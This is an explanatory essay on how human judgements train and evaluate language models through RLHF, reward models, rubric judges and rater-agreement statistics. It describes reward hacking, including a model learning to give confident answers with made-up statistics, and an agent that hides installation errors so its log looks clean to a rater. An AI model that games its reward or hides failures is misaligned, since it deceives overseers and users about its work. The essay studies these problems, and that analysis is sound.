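# How people judge AI outputs, and what those judgements do as training and oversight signals

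## How human judgements are used to train and check AI systems

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models completed a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. A large base model supplied the right name but then continued with notes about a governor, a senator and the calendar. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates in office.

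Developers call this further training post-training. In part of it, they show the model good answers to imitate. But nobody can write down a rule for what makes a condolence letter or a summary good, and a person can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write either. So developers also ask people, called raters (many papers use annotators, labellers or evaluators), to judge the model's outputs. They use these judgements as a supervisory signal, meaning information about an output's quality that can be used to train or correct a model. They also use them to check a finished model, for instance to decide whether it improves on the last one or is safe to release.

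### The forms a judgement takes

The most common form of human judgement used in training is the preference comparison. The rater sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. This is quick, but it records only which output is better, even when both are bad.

A numerical rating also shows how good an output is. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model that set the pattern for much later work, used several forms of judgement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters score the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7. Raters also marked, yes or no, whether the output had specific faults, such as ignoring the instruction, making up facts, giving harmful advice or denigrating a protected class. The team had earlier asked whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped that question because it required raters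 to speculate about how somebody would later use the text.

A rubric makes the questions more specific by listing criteria written for the task at hand. For a question about chest pain, the list might include whether the answer advises calling an ambulance and whether it names the warning signs. The rater marks each item, and the marks add up to a score.

Other judgements come from users rather than hired raters. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, a chat may be used to train models if the user gives feedback on it with the thumbs buttons. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one, and the site uses the votes to rank models. In both cases the person judging also wrote the prompt and so knows what it meant, whereas a hired rater usually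 has to guess.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such judgements to train a model. It trains the model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. The method relies on predictions because raters see only a small fraction of what the model writes during training.

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a base model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

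The team used the pairs to fit a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict a score for any output. It was itself a language model, altered so that it read a prompt and an answer and gave out a single number. Raters had never supplied such numbers, only orderings. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in score into a probability of being preferred. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

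P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. A lead of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), which is 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), which is 88%. Another way to read the formula is in odds: each extra point multiplies the odds that a rater picks A by 2.718.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The loss is therefore much larger when the scores strongly favour the response the rater rejected than when they favour it only slightly.

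| Lead of the answer the rater chose | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the answers their contractors had written. The formula also relies on assumptions about the people who judge, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that using it does not mean claiming that human values really are a single number.

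To test how well the reward models predicted human preferences, the team divided its raters into five groups, trained models on the judgements of four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted which answer a rater preferred 69.6% of the time for new raters, against 72.4% for raters whose judgements were in the training data. They had therefore learned something that carried over to new raters, though they still mispredicted about three pairs in ten.

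The last stage used about 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. InstructGPT wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more probable. To keep InstructGPT close to the model that had imitated the contractors, the team subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the penalty is 2.3β.

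In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. These results measure rater approval, which the training was designed to increase. Other measures improved too. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

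### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

A reward model is a proxy for answer quality. Developers cannot measure quality directly, so they train on a prediction of what raters would choose. Small errors in the score do little damage when it only describes answers, but they start to matter when training uses it to determine which answers the AI system will give in future.

Suppose a model answers medical questions in two ways. In 99% of cases it gives a short, correct answer, which deserves a 5 and gets a 5 from the reward model. In the other 1% it gives a long, confident answer containing a made-up statistic. That answer deserves a 3, but the reward model gives it a 6 because the raters liked the detail and couldn't check the figure. Before training, the average score is 5.01 and the average deserved score is 4.98, so the reward model looks excellent. Training then makes high-scoring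 answers more common, while the raters and the reward model stay the same. By the time the long answers make up 90% of the output, the average score has risen to 5.9 and the average deserved score has fallen to 3.2.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if training rewards whatever gets past reviewers, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument concerns future AI research agents and is not based on an experiment, but the same reasoning applies wherever AI systems are trained to gain human approval.

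The penalty for drifting in the InstructGPT procedure keeps the model's answers close to the kind that raters had compared, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. This limits the damage from wrong scores but does not correct them. The team could also collect new comparisons of the newly trained model's answers and fit a new reward model to them. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on relatively few of the kind of answers that optimizing for its scores would produce.

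### Human judgement in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert traces this change using models whose developers published their training methods. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs, then briefly on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as unit tests for code or known answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, used verifiable rewards for its main stage of training. A final stage added reward models fitted to preferences, alongside more reasoning problems, to refine the model. The companies behind the leading commercial models have not released full details, so outsiders know about current practice only from open models and partial disclosures.

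For the many tasks that have no automatic check, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, an LLM judge assesses each one, and the results combine into a single reward. This arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Rubric rewards and verifiable rewards overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats verifiable rewards as the special case in which a program can check every criterion, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining the two kinds of reward did better than using either alone.

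People still take part in this arrangement, but at different points. Some shape the criteria, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). In other cases, a model drafts rubrics, which are then filtered using earlier human choices. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that already has a preference label, then checks whether each rubric supports the original preference.

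People also test automated judges by comparing their scores with human ones. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers call it infeasible to collect dense human feedback throughout a training run. Instead, two of them scored model responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics as their automated judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human and automated scores differed by 0.095 on average. That is close, though the sample is small and the raters were the paper's own authors. Because both used the same rubrics, the result shows that the judge applied them much as its designers would, but not whether the rubrics described a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training optimises a model to pass the rubric, which only approximates the goal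 behind it.

Even projects that train without human preferences tend to use human judgements to evaluate the result. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used no human preference data to improve a model's creative writing, but reported as evidence of success that people preferred the new model to the one it started from 70.5% of the time. Four raters ranked research reports written by the *QUEST* (2026) system against those of three rivals on 100 tasks, with the systems' names hidden and the order shuffled. The stated criteria were readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well each report followed the instructions, but did not include factual accuracy.

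Laboratories' own documents confirm that they still use human raters, but give little detail. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic says it uses crowd workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into misbehaving). It also reports alignment scores from an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, but does not say how many judgements this includes.

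Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. They think some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, are still easy to judge, so human feedback on them gives a reliable signal. On others, such as deciding what a body of research implies, they think human judgement is systematically flawed. As automatic checks take over the crisp tasks, a larger share of human judging goes to fuzzy ones, including those where raters do worst. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from the same concern. It lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons people can introduce systematic error into a training signal.

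### Reliability, validity and the effect of optimisation

Whether such judgements are good enough is several questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

Reliability is the extent to which a judgement is repeated, by the same rater later or by another rater. InstructGPT's raters, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Validity is the extent to which a judgement measures what it is taken to measure. Suppose five raters all prefer the same summary, which contains a false figure that none of them checked against the original document. Their judgement is perfectly reliable but wrong as a measure of accuracy, and hiring five more raters who work the same way would not help. Judgements can also be valid when raters disagree. Raters who disagree about a poem may each be reporting their own taste correctly, and the mistake is then to average their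 answers and treat the result as a fact about the poem.

The validity of a judgement depends on what the developer takes it to mean. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters, who had not written the prompts, might misread what the user wanted. They also told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because these were what the researchers really cared about. A contractor who followed both instructions faithfully could therefore prefer one answer to a prompt in training and a different one in evaluation.

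Training on a judgement also changes the outputs that people will judge next. In the medical example above, a study of the original answers would have found the raters consistent and almost always right. They misjudged only one in a hundred of those answers, but that kind of answer became the usual one after the model trained on their approval.

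## Theory: what reward learning assumes about the people who judge

Fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula only works if people choose roughly as the formula says they do.

Economists call a formula of this kind a random-utility model. Each output has a fixed value to the rater, chance adds a random amount to it, and the rater picks whichever total is higher. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, set out the conditions under which this gives exactly the standard formula: the random amounts must be independent of each other and follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. Many papers also multiply the difference in scores by a rationality parameter, here written w:

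P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × (r(A) − r(B))))

Setting w to 1 gives the original formula. When the better answer scores 1 point higher than the other, a rater with w = 5 picks it 99% of the time, and a rater with w = 0 picks it half the time. Developers normally use the same w for every rater and every question.

Anyone who fits this model to a pile of comparisons takes four things for granted:

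- Each rater has a preference between the two outputs before being asked, and it stays the same from one day, or one wording, to the next.
- Errors are random. They make choices less predictable but do not push them in a particular direction.
- Irrelevant alternatives make no difference, so the odds of picking A over B do not depend on what else is on offer.
- One scale fits everyone, so judgements from different people can go into the same pool.

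Psychologists and political scientists had found evidence against all of these assumptions long before anyone trained a language model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply much of that research to RLHF. They think raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that the problems arise in judgements about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

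### Answers without opinions behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly correlated on several political issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. According to later work that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option. Comparisons that require people to pick a winner don't offer that option.

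Non-attitudes do more harm when people without an opinion all rely on the same cue than when they guess at random. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a real view about two answers, and 54 of those 60 prefer A. A reward model fitted to their votes alone would score A 2.2 points above B. If the other 40 raters guess, A gets about 74 of the 100 votes and its lead falls to about 1 point. The order is still right, but the model underestimates the difference. If the 40 instead all pick the longer answer, and that is B, the vote is 54 to 46 and A's lead falls to 0.16 points.

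Paul Slovic's 1995 paper on the construction of preference describes a less extreme problem. People put a preference together when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. A rater may find a chatbot's neutral answer to a contested question balanced when thinking about fairness and evasive when thinking about candour. Neither reaction is a mistake, and the developer can learn something from both about what the rater cares about.

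A random-utility model can represent a preference that varies with context. If a rater prefers A to B in 75% of the contexts in which the question might come up, the formula scores A 1.1 points higher than B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this as a defensible description of a weak preference, but they object that the formula gives the same result when the rater had no preference, or when the choice depended on the order in which the answers appeared.

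### Errors that lean one way

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may prefer A to B when they choose between them directly, yet give B the higher number when they rate each one separately. No single score can reproduce both judgements. In a project like InstructGPT, where raters both ranked and scored outputs, a rater whose preferences reversed in this way would train the reward model to favour A, then give the trained model a lower score for producing A than for producing B.

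Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing challenges the assumption that raters' errors are random. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing but lead people to different choices. Collecting more judgements averages out random errors but not a framing effect, because most of the new raters lean the same way as the old ones. The reward model then learns quite accurately that people approve more of one wording.

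Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that people's choices alone do not contain enough information to work out what mistakes they make and correct for them. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

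A rater who always picks the longer answer may want long answers and be good at choosing them, or may want accurate answers and treat length as a sign of accuracy. The rater may also want short answers and choose wrongly every time, which is absurd but fits the choices just as well. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choice for every pair. In fact, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in any situation.

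When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the absurd accounts are among the simplest. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both halves of the realistic account, so that the person has the opposite goals and acts against them, adds almost nothing to its length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a person's goals from the opposite goals. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are longer.

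Solving this problem requires normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. One is that errors are random. This rules out the absurd accounts, but it also means treating every consistent bias as a goal, so a developer who assumes it will conclude that the rater who trusts long answers wants long answers.

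### Third options

Xu and colleagues illustrate the assumption about irrelevant alternatives with a program that guesses people's favourite pet. Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they split evenly between the answers "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, the standard formula, extended to three options with equal scores, gives each a third of the choices. The predicted share choosing "dog" falls from a half to a third because of a synonym for "cat". Real dog lovers would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would divide between "cat" and "feline".

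Text is full of near-synonyms of this kind, since almost any answer can be slightly reworded. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. Training the reward model on pairs of answers worked as intended. But when each question came with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even if a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's.

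If 70% of raters prefer the informative style and split their votes evenly among three similar answers, each gets about 23%, while the one concise answer gets the remaining 30%. Under the formula, this counts as evidence that the concise answer is better. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which uses pairs. InstructGPT avoided it because its team split each ranking into pairs. A developer who asked raters only to pick a favourite from a list could have this problem.

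### One score for many raters

The trouble in the pet example comes from mixing two kinds of people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the effects of such mixing in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or how they understood a word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

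In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users get slightly better answers, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

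For example, 60 of 100 raters might value answer B over answer A by 1 point, while the other 40 value A over B by 10 points. B wins the vote 60 to 40, so the reward model scores it 0.4 higher. But A has the higher average value, because across all 100 raters, those who prefer A add 4 points in its favour (40 × 10 / 100) and those who prefer B add only 0.6 in B's. The reward model can't correct for this, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred and not by how much. The data would be the same if the 40 cared a thousand times as much as the 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it has.

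Average value may not be the right goal for a developer. Averaging requires a point of value to mean the same thing for different people, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Elections also ignore how strongly people feel, but voters know they are voting, and people who use a thumbs button may not realise that they are in effect voting too.

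Their general theorem is that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another output, averaged over all the other outputs. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

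Under a Borda count, which of two answers scores higher can depend on a third. Suppose 60 raters rank the answers B, A, C and 40 rank them A, C, B. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 140 to 120, but without C, B would win by 60 to 40.

| Answer | Share preferring it, A and B only | Borda count with C included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | – | 20% |

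A overtakes B because everyone prefers A to C, while only 60 raters prefer B to C. This happens even though C is nobody's first choice and no one has changed their mind about A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in a simulation with synthetic preferences. With two options, the trained model almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. After the researchers added a third option, the model switched almost entirely to the other original option. Irrelevant alternatives can therefore affect the result even when a developer collects only pairwise comparisons, because what the reward model learns about A and B depends partly on which other answers are in the data.

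A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60 could put A last by ranking the answers B, C, A. A's count would then drop to 40% and B would win. A hired rater probably has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Under mild conditions, the learned order does match the order of average values if raters' values also vary around the average in the same way for every output, and independently from one output to the next. This assumption is plausible when raters disagree about small matters of style. It fails in a case like the Pell Grant, where a few people have far more at stake in one answer than in others.

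### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far saw what they were judging, but a person supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by running commands or using other software, often sees only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a model in this situation. It assumes that raters form beliefs about what probably happened and judge the behaviour by the value they expect it to have, given those beliefs. Training on such judgements rewards behaviour that looks good given what the rater can see.

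In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −6 because the user will not know to fix it, and leaving the package alone 0. A trusting rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at −1.2. Since this is higher than −4, the rater rewards the agent for hiding the error. The rater would prefer a log showing the error only if they thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely.

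Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the agent's behaviour by more than they would overestimate the behaviour that is actually best, so the agent's behaviour looks better to them. The definition concerns the rater's beliefs and does not require the agent to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues call the opposite fault overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make its work visible. If a rater prefers short logs but suspects that any step missing from the log was skipped, the agent learns to produce longer logs than the rater wants. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

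Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour RLHF favours differs from the truly best behaviour, the favoured behaviour must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The difference would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call that case unrealistic.

Knowing what the rater believes may not be enough to fix the problem. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the learning system can infer only the average value of the two outcomes from the ratings, no matter how much data it has. In the example with the long logs, however, the ratings contain enough information to recover what the rater wants, provided the learning system has a correct model of the rater's beliefs.

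Lang and colleagues tested such a model on four versions of these toy problems, using a simulated rater. Standard RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because, under their theory, the ratings did not determine which behaviour was best.

### Can better models of error absorb these problems?

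Defenders of reward learning can accept all of this and reply that the problem is one crude model of error. A developer could instead give each rater a separate rationality parameter, add terms for particular biases, or model what raters can see.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) provide good evidence for this reply in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and tried to infer their goals. Wrongly assuming that the simulated people's errors were random harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality even made goals easier to infer.

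Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset of real human judgements in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the whole set scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They then trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, using data that didn't include which criteria the raters had applied. When they scored each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy in predicting which answers raters found helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

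It is less clear how accurate a model of human error has to be. For systems that infer goals from demonstrations, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of the person can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals. They also showed that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

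Some faults are also worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) looks at wrong assumptions about the options a person had. Its example is a robot that wrongly assumes a shopper could see both an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. In the worst case, such an error pushes the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants.

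A proposal from May 2026 puts the reply into practice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own rationality parameter. An LLM judge reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter is then

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

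where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply w changes around it. On the larger of their two datasets they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. An estimate of 0.3 then gives w = 0.95, and an estimate of 0.5 gives w = 0.05. With w near zero, the formula predicts a 50% chance for either answer whatever their scores, so the comparison has almost no influence on training. In effect the method is a filter. It can ignore a biased choice but cannot count it as a vote for the other answer.

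The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. For every comparison that favoured the right answer, Horter and colleagues supplied three that favoured the wrong one. A model trained in the standard way on this mixture gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. With the new weights, it gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model before this training. Fixed weights of other sizes, and random weights, did not help.

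This shows that the filter can protect a reward model from a majority of bad votes when something can recognise those votes. The votes were simulated, though, and every question had a known answer. The gains also closely tracked how well the judge detected each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four that it detected little better than chance. The researchers had also corrected the judge beforehand, using 20 labelled examples of each bias. Someone therefore had to decide what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of normative assumption is unavoidable. It is much harder to agree on what counts as a mistake when judging a condolence letter than when judging an answer to a probability question, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge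 a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences.

The weights also don't solve some of the other problems. Low-income students who want to read about the Pell Grant aren't making an error, and neither are the richer students who outvote them, so everyone gets full weight and the result is the same as before. A rater who draws a sensible conclusion from an empty log may also look perfectly rational to a judge reading the same log.

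Ghafouri and colleagues make a related objection to richer error models in general, which is that a single reliability parameter treats different problems as the same. They argue that developers should discard non-attitudes, but respond to constructed preferences by asking a better question and to misunderstood tasks by rewriting the instructions.

### What the theory leaves open

These results show mathematically what follows from certain quantities, but not how large the effects are in practice, because those quantities have to be measured. In the example with 100 raters, the vote and the average value disagree only if the 40 care more than one and a half times as much as the 60. In the software example, the outcome depends on how suspicious the rater is. Horter and colleagues chose the share of biased votes in their data themselves.

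InstructGPT's reward models predicted most choices by new raters, so the standard formula captures something real about how people choose. But accurate prediction does not show that the choices were right. A reward model could predict perfectly that raters will choose the longer answer, even when the shorter one is better.

The classic findings also come from a different task from the one raters do. Converse studied opinions on political issues, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct. To find out how often a rater has no settled view, a researcher has to show the same person the same material more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely allow for this.

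## Repeated ratings: whether raters agree with one another and with themselves

Most published figures on reliability compare different raters, rather than one rater's answers on two occasions.

### What an agreement figure means

InstructGPT's raters picked the same answer about 73% of the time. Two people tossing coins would pick the same answer half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. A statistic called kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

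κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When raters choose between two options and pick each half the time, 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The correction for chance is larger when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each flag 10% of outputs as harmful, they will agree on 82% of outputs by chance, because both pass 81% and both flag 1%. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.44, slightly lower than the kappa for the 73% agreement above.

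For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students trained in political science, read 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and answered one yes-or-no question about each text. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which applies the same idea as kappa to any number of raters. When the question was whether a text dealt with commercial issues, pairs of readers agreed 90% of the time, with an alpha of 0.37. For fiscal policy, they agreed 88% of the time, but alpha was 0.73 because the two labels were more evenly balanced. When a label is rare, changing one label in 100 can also change alpha substantially.

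Scores on a scale need other statistics. Weighted kappa counts a small difference between two scores as less of a disagreement than a large one. A correlation shows whether raters put outputs in a similar order but doesn't measure how harshly they score, so if one rater always scores 20 points lower than another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

None of these figures shows whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. Suppose every pair of answers has a better one, and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). They will also agree 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but, for every pair, 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to show raters the same pairs again. Raters who make random mistakes would repeat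 only 73% of their own choices, while raters with settled tastes would repeat all of them.

### Agreement on different tasks

Fifteen trained raters scored the news summaries in OpenAI's 2020 dataset, part of an early RLHF project, from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the 371 summaries that at least two people had scored. Raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. These values are low partly because most raters often gave the top score of 7, which makes chance agreement more likely.

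Agreement also tends to fall when raters score a degree rather than answer yes or no. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had five people judge chatbot responses for sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear rather than what is true. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.52 when they judged whether the chatbot had challenged or gone along with the user, but 0.21 when they scored how sycophantic the response was from 1 to 5. The panel was weak because Keough was one of the five raters and three of the others were his relatives.

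| Judgement | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text contains negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Whether a text is about fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
| Whether a chatbot challenged the user | – | 0.52 |
| Accuracy of a summary, 1 to 7 | 69% | 0.50 |
| Better of two answers (InstructGPT) | 73% | 0.46 |
| Whether a text is about commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| Coherence of a summary, 1 to 7 | – | 0.31 |
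| How sycophantic a response is, 1 to 5 | – | 0.21 |
| Whether a text uses emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

These studies corrected for chance in different ways, and the InstructGPT figure assumes an even split, so small differences between rows mean little. Where the differences are large, agreement is higher for labels that readers can tie to a particular sentence, such as negative campaigning, than for labels like emotive, where they have to decide for themselves how much feeling is enough.

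*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the highest agreement of all. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.97 across all pairs, and the lowest was 0.94. A very small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, wrote the answers to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Most answers were only a sentence or two long. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, and raters agree more easily when answers differ widely in quality. Developers now mostly compare answers from strong models, where the differences are smaller. Still, 0.94 is remarkably high for a 100-point scale that covers writing as well as mathematics, and Tiwari does not say who the raters were or how they were trained.

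### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one rater gave different scores to the same or similar material. They used two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers to their own prompts, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

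In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were all identical. The researchers sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong:

- They called 25 cases non-attitudes. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They put 14 down to constructed preferences. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.
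- They attributed four to measurement artefacts, meaning problems with the task or with how the rater carried it out. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's message back got 47 from a rater who at another time gave it 1.
- They classed one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The rater gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

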